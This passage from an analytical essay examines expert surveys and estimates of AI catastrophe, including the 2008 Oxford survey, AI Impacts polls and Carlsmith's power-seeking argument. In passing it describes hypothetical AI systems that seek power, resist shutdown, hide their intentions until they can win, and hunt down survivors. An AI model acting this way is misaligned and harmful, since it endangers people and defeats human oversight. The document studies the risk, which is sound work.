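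Hanson points out that large wars and plagues often begin as small ones that go wrong. An epidemic spreads until it runs out of people it can infect or somebody contains it, and the virus doesn't search for the people it missed. A small outbreak therefore has many opportunities to die out. Such a process could plausibly produce many small disasters and a few huge ones.

An AI that pursued a goal might hunt down survivors if they could interfere with its plans. Distance and hidden supplies protect people less well from an intelligent opponent that is looking for them than from a disaster that spreads blindly. This would push the outcome towards Hanson's hard cutoff. The AI might also avoid small attacks that would warn people of the danger, and wait until it could win. Deaths from AI would then cluster at the two ends of the scale, with many futures in which nobody dies and a few in which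 everyone does.

But a goal can also give an AI a reason to stop before it kills everyone. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) contends that even if artificial agents would seek some power, more argument is needed to show that their goals would require enough to disempower humanity permanently. An AI that wanted only to avoid being shut down, or to control a limited supply of resources, might kill a great many people and have no reason to kill the rest.

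An AI could also try to kill everyone and fail. The first-mover argument excludes this because it rests on the assumption that one AI gets so far ahead that nobody can resist it. Hanson doubted that a single project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, and he argued the point at length with Yudkowsky in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). If there were several AIs of similar strength, and armies and governments could still fight back, a hostile AI might lose after killing a million or a billion people.

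The power law therefore gives a poor estimate of the chance of an intermediate-sized AI disaster, but it is a useful reason not to rule one out. Such a disaster is unlikely only if the AI has both a reason to kill everyone and the ability to do it without a long fight, and superhuman intelligence alone does not guarantee either.

### A million deaths and a surviving humanity

The AI row contains some evidence that participants expected disasters that humanity would survive. If everyone answered all the questions and the number of participants was odd, the counting argument above shows that at least one person gave 10% or more to a million deaths and 5% or less to a billion. If the number was even, it shows only that someone's two answers were at least five percentage points apart. Either way, that person thought there was at least a 5% chance of an AI disaster that killed more than a million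 people but fewer than a billion. The medians do not show whether anyone else agreed.

Because the AI question counted total deaths, readers also cannot tell from the medians whether participants expected a smaller disaster before a larger one. A participant who expected one AI to kill two million people in 2050 and another to kill everyone in 2080 would give the same probability for a million deaths as for extinction. Equal answers are therefore compatible with a belief that humanity would survive its first AI catastrophe and have time to learn from it. Yudkowsky denied that humanity would get this second chance, but the survey did not test whether the audience believed him.

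At least half of those who answered the question gave a 10% chance or less to a million deaths from superintelligent AI. If their answers were coherent, none of them can have given more than a 10% chance to a disaster that killed a million people but left humanity alive.

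## Who answered, what may have biased them, and how the figures were used

This report has so far taken the answers at face value, but Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking them with a grain of salt. They warned of two biases, the availability heuristic and unpacking bias, and of "old-fashioned optimism and pessimism". They did not say how large these effects were or in which direction they worked. Some almost certainly raised the AI figures, while others could have raised or lowered them.

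### People who choose to attend

People who think civilisation is quite safe were unlikely to attend a four-day conference on global catastrophic risks in July, so self-selection should have raised the estimates for every cause in the survey.

Readers disagree about how this affects the AI estimates. Some dismiss the 5% figure because the poll sampled people who were more worried than most. Others reply that most attendees worked on asteroids, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, astrophysics or cost-benefit analysis and had no professional reason to overstate the risk from AI. Yet their median estimate for extinction from AI was 5%, more than a quarter of their 19% median for extinction from all causes.

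The reply supports AI's place in the ranking better than it supports the 5%. If pessimistic people double all their answers, AI's share of the total stays the same, but the 5% is still twice what it should be. The event may also have attracted people with an unusual interest in future technology, who would probably move AI and nanotechnology up the ranking. According to Reason, the audience included James Hughes, who headed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the host was known for its research on human enhancement.

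A recent study gives some idea of how large self-selection bias can be. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department moderated. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's answers before and after the event. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both polls.

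The main question was how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer before Soares spoke was in the 40–60% range. When 1,321 AI researchers answered almost the same question in 2023, their median was 5%.

Self-selection is the obvious explanation for a tenfold gap, but Kestin and Soares list several others:

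- They told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The researchers got no such instruction, and some of them may have counted on governments to step in.
- More than two years of rapid progress in AI separated the two polls.
- AI researchers differ from the public in ways that could lower their answers. People who expect AI to end in disaster may avoid the career, for example.
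- The researchers typed in any number they liked, while the audience chose among seven boxes.

The answer boxes might have affected the results, because a person with no idea may well tick the middle box, which was 40–60%, the fourth of seven. Only 17% of the audience were very or completely confident in their first answer. Rounding alone cannot explain much, since a person who believed 5% would have ticked one of the two lowest boxes.

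One result from Harvard bears on a further defence of the Oxford figures, which is that people at such a conference give high answers because they know the most. Kestin and Soares asked how much each person had already heard about the arguments for existential risk from AI. Before the talk, people who had heard a great deal gave roughly the same estimates as people who had heard little. In that audience, at least, the choice to attend went with high estimates and familiarity didn't. (The measure is crude, because people rated their own familiarity.)

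The Harvard study shows that a poll of an audience can be a very poor guide to what people who didn't attend think, but it doesn't justify dividing the Oxford median by ten. The Harvard event had an alarming title about AI, so it attracted people with views on AI. The Oxford conference was advertised as covering catastrophes in general and gave AI one lecture in twenty, so its audience was probably selected less strongly for views on AI than for views on catastrophe as a whole.

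### Blank answers

Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers. If some of those blanks meant zero, the published figures are too high, and we can calculate how far the ranking of answers shifts with simple arithmetic.

Suppose 40 people return the form and 10 leave the AI extinction box empty. The published median is then halfway between the 15th and 16th of the 30 remaining answers, counted from the lowest. If the ten blanks were really zeros, the correct median is halfway between the 10th and 11th. In general, if a share b of the forms are blank and all the blanks mean zero, the correct median is the answer this far up the list of written answers:

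(0.5 − b) / (1 − b)

If blank answers meant zero and a tenth of the forms were blank, the correct median would be 44% of the way up the written answers, ranked from lowest to highest, instead of halfway. With a quarter blank, it would be a third of the way up, and with half blank, it would be zero. How much the median changes depends on how the answers are spread. If many people wrote exactly 5%, a few extra zeros would make no difference.

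The problem is probably worst for the causes that people thought least likely, since few people will enter a figure as small as 0.001%. The median of 0.03% for extinction by nuclear terrorism is therefore more suspect than the 5% for AI.

Blanks that meant "no opinion" could also have raised the AI figure. An asteroid specialist who had never thought about machine intelligence might have skipped that row, leaving it to people interested in the subject. Blanks could instead have lowered the figure, because a worried person may refuse to put a number on something so uncertain.

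### What comes to mind, and what is on the list

The availability heuristic is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It makes people exaggerate vivid or recent dangers and overlook unfamiliar ones. It should raise the survey's estimates for wars and pandemics, because people remember many examples of them.

How easily people could recall or picture a disaster could have biased the AI estimates in either direction. Nobody could remember an AI catastrophe, which should have kept the estimates low. But fiction had supplied plenty of examples, which could have raised them by making such a catastrophe easy to picture, regardless of how probable it was. *Reason* reports that after the AI lecture Hughes wondered aloud how long it would be before "Sarah Connor Brigades" were shooting AI researchers to prevent the future shown in the *Terminator* films.

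Unpacking bias has a clearer direction, because when a question splits a broad possibility into named parts, people's estimates for the parts usually add up to more than other people's estimates for the whole. In the classic experiment, reported in *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students for the chance that a randomly selected death in the United States was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average answers were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. Both versions covered the same deaths, but the list reminded people of heart disease and cancer.

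Listing eight causes on the Oxford form probably raised the figures for those causes, compared with a form that asked only about extinction in general. The eight medians for extinction add up to slightly less than the 19% for extinction from any cause, but this is only weak evidence against such an effect, because the same people answered both kinds of question. Sandberg and Bostrom's appendix presents the causes in an order that matches none of the rankings by probability, with total extinction risk at the end. If this was the order of the form, participants had already considered eight causes before they estimated the total, which could have inflated the 19% as well. Giving half the participants a form with only the last question would have tested this properly.

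The estimates also depend on how finely the form divided each subject. It gave nanotechnology two rows and AI only one. Separate rows for an AI that escapes control and an AI used as a weapon might well have produced a larger combined figure. Unpacking bias therefore probably raised the estimate for AI relative to dangers with no row, such as asteroids, and lowered it relative to nanotechnology.

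### A room that heard the same talks

Pooling many guesses works best when people make different mistakes. In *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) trace the idea to the Condorcet jury theorem, which concerns votes on a yes-or-no question. If 101 voters judge independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority has about an 84% chance of being right. If 100 of them copy the other voter, the majority's chance is still 55%.

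The theorem also assumes that each voter has some real evidence. If each has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority of 101 independent voters is right only about 16% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that figure further. It is far from obvious whether people in 2008 had a better or worse than 50% chance of being right about superintelligent AI.

Numerical estimates behave in a similar way. If n people make errors of equal size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

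n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors of 50 people have a correlation of 0.2, their average is only as reliable as the average of 4.6 people with independent errors. The formula applies to averages, but shared error also makes medians less reliable.

Many things at the conference could have led respondents to make the same error. According to Reason, Joseph Cirincione of the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation concerned with nuclear weapons, told the audience that an all-out nuclear war would immediately kill 105 to 230 million Americans and 28 to 56 million Russians. The total, 133 to 286 million, is well above the survey's first threshold and far below its second. Anybody who started from these figures had to estimate how many more people would die of cold and hunger afterwards. If Cirincione's numbers were wrong, many of the answers about nuclear war would be wrong in the same direction.

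Shared error pushes the answers toward the speakers' views, which Ronald Bailey's Reason article indicates. Bailey writes that the presenters accepted that nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, though catastrophic, could not cause human extinction. He puts self-improving AI and nanotechnology among the threats that could.

The medians for extinction mostly follow this division. AI and nanotech weapons rank well above nuclear wars and nuclear terrorism, but nanotech accidents rank below nuclear wars. Participants also did not fully adopt the speakers' view. The median for nuclear wars was 1%, so at least half of those who answered gave them a 1% or greater chance of killing everyone.

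The lectures did not necessarily produce the ranking, because the speakers and their audience may have already agreed before the conference. Many of the speakers had written chapters for the conference book, and people who come to hear a group of authors have often read their work.

The Harvard study is better evidence that a lecture can change such estimates, because Kestin and Soares polled the same people before and after the event. It consisted of a talk of about 13 minutes, a 35-minute conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and 13 minutes of questions. Afterwards, 29 of the 89 people chose a higher range and 6 chose a lower one. The median rose to the 60–80% range. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine moved up and none moved down. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down.

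An expert on influenza or asteroids who heard Yudkowsky speak in 2008 was probably in a similar position to the Harvard newcomers. Respondents who completed the form after the AI lecture may therefore have given higher answers than those who completed it before. Kestin and Soares concede that politeness or social pressure may also explain some of the change in answers at Harvard, although their poll was anonymous.

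### Pooled guesses and the alternatives

Rowe and Beard, writing for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, class the Oxford survey as simple aggregation of subjective opinions. They compare this method with several others, and the table gives their ratings for four of them.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Simplicity | Ease of communicating and using results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
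| One person's opinion | Low | High | High | High |
| Simple pooling of opinions | Medium | Low | High | High |
| Calibration weighting | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Delphi method | High | High | Low | High |

These are rough judgements, and one is odd because it is hard to see why a single person's guess should handle uncertainty better than the pooled guesses of fifty people.

Calibration weighting, which Rowe and Beard call the classical approach, comes from the risk analyst Roger Cooke. The organisers first ask experts test questions with checkable answers, then give more weight to those who came closer to the truth when combining answers to the real question. Rowe and Beard cite evidence that this method clearly beats a plain average or median in other fields. For existential risk, they raise the same doubt as in their later review with Fox, that success at short-term prediction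 may be a poor guide to success at long-term prediction. They see no particular reason to expect even a positive correlation between the two.

The Delphi method can be used without a track record. A panel answers a questionnaire, and a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. The panel then answers again, perhaps several times, and people with extreme answers have to explain them. This would have worked well for the AI estimates. A participant who wrote 5% for both a billion deaths and extinction would have had to say why an AI disaster that large would leave no survivors, and somebody would surely have asked what counted as superintelligent.

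One weakness of Delphi is that the summaries tell people what others think, so later answers are less independent than the first ones. Holding an unusual view also means extra work, which can feel like a punishment and may persuade a stubborn but correct outlier to give in. Panels also don't always agree. Rowe and Beard mention a hepatitis C study in which the experts' estimates stayed too far apart to give precise probabilities. They argue that a failure to agree about existential risk would be useful information, because people in this field often overstate their confidence.

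Neither method would have changed who answered. A Delphi panel of the same attendees would have produced better-argued answers from an equally self-selected group. Rowe and Beard's other suggestions address this problem more directly. They propose recruiting suitable experts deliberately, telling them about the known biases, and letting them take part remotely and anonymously. They admit that remote, anonymous participation may not achieve much in a field where most people know one another.

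Rowe and Beard regard a survey like the Oxford one as a reasonable first step in areas with very little information. They distinguish between using probabilities to predict events, to set priorities and to coordinate different groups, and only prediction strictly needs accurate numbers. Setting priorities requires a ranking, and coordination may require only a figure that enough people will accept for the time being. The Oxford figures are better suited to setting priorities and coordination than to prediction, though a bias that favours one cause over another can distort a ranking too.

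### What later writers took from the survey

Bostrom was fairly careful when he cited the survey. In a footnote to *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he gives the 19% median for extinction from all causes, calls the poll informal, and warns that the respondents' views do not necessarily represent those of the wider expert community. He leaves out the medians for a million and a billion deaths.

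According to Rowe and Beard, *Global Challenges* (2015), which Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong wrote for the Global Challenges Foundation, cites the Oxford survey as its only source for the probability of unknown future risks. The survey is a poor source for that, because one could get a figure for unknown risks only by subtracting one set of medians from another. Participants suggested further dangers, including unknowable ones, but Sandberg and Bostrom report no probabilities for these.

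The 2015 report did distinguish two levels of severity, but not by death toll. The lower was an event that could set off a chain leading to the collapse of civilisation, and the upper was permanent collapse or the death of everyone. For nuclear war over the next hundred years, it gave probabilities of 5% for the lower level and 0.005% for the upper. Rowe and Beard complain that the method behind its probabilities was not transparent and suggest using Delphi for future editions.

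In a 2017 paper on the cost-effectiveness of biosecurity, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie used the survey's median estimates for extinction from natural and engineered pandemics, 0.05% and 2%. According to Rowe and Beard, they acknowledged the survey's weaknesses. They also compared the survey with estimates made in other ways, which few others have done. One of these was based on the risk that accidents or misuse in research on dangerous pathogens would cause a pandemic, and on the assumption that one such pandemic in ten thousand would threaten humanity's existence. It put the risk at no more than 0.00008% a year. The survey's 2%, spread evenly over the 92 years to 2100, is about 0.022% a year, some 270 times that upper limit.

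Millett and Snyder-Beattie chose the one in ten thousand as a deliberately cautious guess, and their model covered only one source of engineered pandemics, so the gap does not show that the conference's estimate was 270 times too high. Still, a reader who saw only the 2% estimate would not suspect that another method could give a much smaller one.

An online bibliography lists *Global catastrophic risks 2016* (2016), by Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, but the abstract it gives is the opening of the 2008 survey. Anyone who relied on that entry could mistake the results of an informal 2008 poll for the main results of a report published eight years later.

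Aird's 2020 database is more careful. It gives the survey's extinction medians, labels them as medians and keeps the 2100 deadline, which corrects Beard, Rowe and Fox, who wrote in their review that there was no deadline. Two years before the review, Rowe and Beard had included the deadline in the appendix to their own working paper, which gives the AI figure as a 5% probability of extinction "before 2100".

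Aird also warns that the estimates in the database are unlikely to be very independent, because many of the forecasters had probably talked to one another or seen one another's numbers. The whole field may therefore share the problem of the survey respondents who sat in the same lecture hall. Ten later estimates near 5% would be much weaker evidence if some of the forecasters had anchored on the first estimate than if all ten had worked independently.

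A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a later poll of people who work on long-term AI risk, cautioned about comparing the 5% with newer figures. The Oxford participants estimated only the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100, whereas many later polls cover existential catastrophe, a wider category. The commenter doubted that this explained much of the difference between the figures, because their impression was that researchers in 2008 mostly had extinction by superintelligence in mind.

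Later work cited the medians for a million and a billion deaths less often than the extinction figures. Bostrom's footnote, Rowe and Beard's entry on AI and Aird's database all give only the extinction figures. Aird's omission is the most notable because the database has a separate sheet for less extreme outcomes, which lists catastrophes that kill over a billion people as an example. Aird explains that this sheet is mostly empty because such disasters were further from the project's main concern and estimates of them seemed much easier to find elsewhere. That may be true for wars and pandemics, but the Oxford survey was one of the few sources of such estimates for AI.

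## Surveys of AI researchers that asked only about the worst outcome

Four years after the Oxford survey, Bostrom began a more careful one with the philosopher Vincent C. Müller. They defined their main term, invited AI researchers as well as philosophers, and reported how many people replied. But they did not ask about a million or a billion deaths, and neither did the larger surveys of AI researchers that followed.

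The AI researcher Donald Michie asked a similar question in 1972, when he polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Some of them rated the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who did called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

### Müller and Bostrom's five outcomes

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report 170 replies to 549 invitations, a response rate of 31%. They collected the replies in 2012 and 2013, but the paper did not appear on a preprint server until 2025.

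They coined "high-level machine intelligence" to avoid terms that some researchers disliked, and defined it as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents had to assume that such a machine would exist at some point, then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table gives the average answers for the two worst effects.

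| Group | Replies | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 17% | 18% |
| Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 13% | 18% |

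The overall 18% depends heavily on who replied. The two conference groups gave about two thirds of the replies, and if the four groups had been weighted equally, the average would have been 14%.

Müller and Bostrom describe the split as between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. The labels are a little odd, because they also write that most people at the general intelligence conferences did technical work. Self-selection may explain the split better. The people who gave the high answers had chosen to attend conferences on the big questions about AI, which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, while the other two groups came from a membership list and a citation ranking.

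The 18% is also an average, whereas the Oxford figures are medians, so it doesn't show that concern had more than tripled since 2008.

Some people refused to take part on principle, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference. He called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To find out whether other non-respondents thought the same, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, pressed them by email and got three replies. They found no sign that these three expected high-level machine intelligence later than the other respondents did. They compared only the predicted dates, so the check doesn't show whether non-respondents would have given different estimates of catastrophe.

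### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led four surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The first three, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, kept Müller and Bostrom's five outcomes but relabelled the worst one "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They also defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly, as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

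*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes a second type of question, added after 2016, about how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some randomly chosen respondents got a version that named human inability to control AI as the cause. In 2023, others got a version limited to the next 100 years. The medians were as follows.

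| Round | Replies to the survey | Extremely bad, assuming high-level machine intelligence | Extinction or disempowerment | The same, from inability to control AI | The same, within 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 5% | 10% | Not asked |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% |

The general extinction question had only 149 answers in 2022 but 1,321 in 2023, when the average was 16.2%, according to Kestin and Soares.

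The median answer to the version about losing control of AI was 10%, twice the median for the general version, even though losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. Different people answered the two versions, however, and their answers were closer than the medians suggest. In 2023, 51% of those asked about losing control gave at least 10%, compared with 47% of those asked the general version. Because many people answer in round numbers, this difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median.

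The 2023 figures are still the current ones from this series. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace wrote that its results were coming soon. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call the 2023 round the most recent large survey of experts. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still used it as the benchmark for AI researchers. That paper put the same question to 241 language models, and it warns that their answers probably reflect published polls, among other things.

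Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The two questions differ, and support for a slowdown cannot be converted into a probability of extinction.

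### Who answered, and what they were asked

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that many researchers who saw little risk had never opened the survey.

Of those who answered the question about long-run effects, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. A rough calculation suggests that about 49% of the people who didn't reply would have to think the same for the median of everyone invited to be 5% or more. That median would therefore fall below 5% if non-respondents were only somewhat less worried than respondents.

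In *FAQ*, Grace (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that there was such a gap. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts offered people $50 to take part, which should have attracted some who had no special interest in the subject. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. The best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, which an excess of worried enthusiasts cannot explain.

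Sceptics may still have stayed away in protest. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. Dreyfus had turned down Müller and Bostrom for much the same reason a decade earlier.

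Grace puts such refusals at perhaps 10% of non-respondents, and thinks even that unlikely. The figure comes from an informal poll with only 12 replies. Even if it is right and all the refusers would have answered below 5%, about 53% of everyone invited would still give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, provided the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied. The median would therefore still be at least 5%, though by a small margin.

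Surveys with such long invitation lists often get response rates of 15% or less. Grace compares this with the 4% response rate of a more recent University College London survey, which had over 4,000 respondents. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam writes that the London results suggest researchers are not concerned. The two surveys may conflict less than their headlines suggest, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something else. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues ranked eleven scenarios by extreme concern, and catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh.

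Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored the survey invitation, suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply because they receive less email. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the estimates of extremely bad outcomes. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from donors in effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Grace replied that such surveys are easy to fund, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money is used to pay respondents to reduce bias.

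The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part and later regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. This complaint is harder to answer, and it applies equally to the Oxford survey. Grace accepts that the numbers are rough and that answers shift with the wording. She sees disproving the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction as one of the surveys' main uses. They do that well, and would even if the true median were 2%.

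People may also write 5% when they mean something far smaller. In one experiment that Grace discusses, researchers first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The estimates were nearly a million times lower than under the usual wording. Grace replies that someone who means almost zero would more naturally write 0% or 1%, and that nobody seems to have replicated the result. If the result holds, it would also cast doubt on the Oxford survey's 5% estimate.

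### Why the recurring 5% is not a replication

These surveys asked thousands of AI researchers different questions from the Oxford survey's, so arriving at the same number does not confirm the Oxford median for extinction.

The Oxford participants estimated the chance that superintelligent AI would kill everyone before 2100. AI Impacts asked about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence on the assumption that it will exist, and set no deadline. If someone gives extinction a 5% chance on that assumption, but sees only a 40% chance of such a machine by 2100, their estimate of extinction by that route before 2100 is at most 2%.

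The respondents' own dates are too inconsistent to make this conversion for the whole group. Their combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047. It put the 50% date for the automation of every occupation at 2116, although a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job.

The direct question about extinction drops the assumption but still has no deadline. It also includes disempowerment, which might not kill enough people to reach even the lowest threshold in the Oxford survey. Grace concedes that the answers do not distinguish literal extinction from disempowerment, and sees some evidence that extinction accounts for only a small part of them. The version limited to 100 years is the closest match to the 2008 survey, but it also includes disempowerment and runs to 2123.

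All these differences make the later questions broader than the Oxford one. If the AI researchers had also answered the Oxford question, and each had answered consistently, their median might have been much lower than the 5% they gave to the broader question, but it could not have been higher.

The median also hides changes of opinion. Between 2022 and 2023 it stayed at 5%, but the average chance respondents gave an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. If about a dozen more of the 559 people who answered in 2022 had written 10% instead of 5%, the median would have been 10% that year and would have fallen to 5% in 2023.

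Not every survey has produced 5%. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers from two of the same conferences about the same five outcomes, and Grace and colleagues report that the median response for "extremely bad" was 2%.

### What "on balance bad" leaves out

The five outcomes cannot serve as a scale of disaster severity, because they describe the net effect of AI on humanity in the long run, whereas a death-toll threshold is based only on deaths and leaves out any benefits. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, yet many people would call the overall effect of motor vehicles good. Likewise, an AI disaster that killed ten million people might belong under "on balance good" if a century of better medicine followed.

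Two researchers could give identical answers to the survey, 13% to "on balance bad" and 5% to "extremely bad", and still disagree about how likely AI is to kill a million people. The first might fear mass unemployment and government surveillance, and think AI will kill a million people only if it kills everyone. The second might expect wars and engineered epidemics, and put the chance of a million deaths at 40%, mostly in futures that turn out well in the end.

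The "extremely bad" answers don't even give a minimum for the chance of a billion deaths, because an existential catastrophe need not kill anybody.

The 2023 survey came closest to asking about an intermediate catastrophe in its list of eleven scenarios. In one scenario, AI would let dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 73% of respondents thought this deserved substantial or extreme concern. As Grace and colleagues point out, people may call a scenario concerning because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and the answers do not show which reason applied.

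A 2022 poll by Michael and colleagues set a lower threshold. It asked researchers in computational linguistics whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The immediate deaths in such a war would fall between the Oxford survey's first two thresholds, according to Cirincione's figures. Of the 327 participants, 36% agreed. Someone who thought the probability was 1% could reasonably have called it plausible, so the 36% is not an estimate of the probability.

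## Carlsmith's estimate of a trillion-dollar AI failure and of what follows it

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) calculates a probability from several estimates, whereas the surveys described so far asked people for the final figure. Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, divided one route to existential catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied the probabilities together. One premise is about damage of more than a trillion dollars, so the calculation includes a lower level of severity that the big surveys of AI researchers left out.

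The argument concerns AI systems that can beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make plans to reach goals and understand what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith worries that such a system may try to get power that nobody meant it to have, because more power helps with almost any goal. He contrasts this with a nuclear meltdown, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not actively resist cleanup.

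All six premises have a deadline of 2070, and each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
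| Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the final product to 5%. Unlike the Oxford medians, his intermediate products all come from one person, so subtracting one from another is safe. Carlsmith therefore gave an 8.1% chance (13.5% minus 5.4%) to AI systems causing a trillion dollars of damage without permanently disempowering humanity by 2070.

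Carlsmith thought that people would often contain such a failure. A power-seeking AI system would still need computing hardware, money and secrecy, and it might face opposition from other AI systems as well as from humans. A frightening incident could also lead to product recalls, new laws or an international ban. Carlsmith noted that nuclear accidents helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. But climate change, his counterexample, is still getting worse more than a century after scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. He gave a trillion-dollar failure a 40% chance of leading to humanity's disempowerment because the two are very far apart, although he thought that a world already damaged that badly by AI would be in a dire position.

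### How the steps compare with 2008

The Oxford medians for superintelligent AI were 10%, 5% and 5%, and Carlsmith's last three products are 13.5%, 5.4% and 5.1%. In both sets, the second figure is at most half the first, and the third is the same as the second or slightly lower.

The estimates are similar at the highest level of harm mostly by coincidence. In the Oxford survey, the step from a billion deaths to extinction depended on the factual question of whether an AI disaster that large would leave survivors. Carlsmith's 95% is largely a judgement about values. Permanent disempowerment might leave billions of people alive, so he had to judge whether a future run by AI systems that nobody chose to put in charge would be much worse than the one humanity could otherwise have had. He thought it very likely would be, though he admits he had not considered this premise for long.

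Carlsmith's argument also has no step for a billion deaths. If a group of AI systems killed two billion people and the survivors then shut them all down, the disaster would count toward the 8.1%, as would a financial crash that killed almost nobody.

### Dollars and deaths

For scale, Carlsmith cites Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160 billion in 2021 dollars, or about a sixth of a trillion. He also cites estimates of $770 billion for Chernobyl and $16 trillion for COVID-19 in the United States alone.

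The number of deaths that would accompany a trillion dollars of damage depends on the kind of failure. Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people, so six Katrinas, or about a trillion dollars of damage, would kill fewer than 12,000. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, or very roughly 70,000 per trillion dollars. Bostrom and Cirkovic's benchmark for a global catastrophe, 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, equates a million deaths with a trillion dollars. The highest of these rates is more than 80 times the lowest. An attack that froze the banks of rich countries for a month could easily pass Carlsmith's threshold but not the Oxford survey's, while an epidemic in poor countries could do the reverse.

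So 13.5% is not an estimate of the chance that AI kills a million people. Judging from the examples, I think a trillion dollars is usually the easier threshold to reach, since even the pandemic rate is far below a million deaths per trillion dollars.

 

Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute about a 2022 tournament, nevertheless lists Carlsmith's figure, rounded to 14%, beside forecasts that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity. A footnote gives the premise behind the figure, but a reader who looks only at the table could easily mistake the 14% for a forecast of deaths.

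### What the premises leave out

Carlsmith counts only harm from AI systems that seek power because something is wrong with their goals. He excludes cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people or a faulty goal leads to catastrophe without power-seeking. If a dictator used obedient AI weapons to kill millions, or a warning system mistook a flock of birds for missiles, any resulting deaths would not count.

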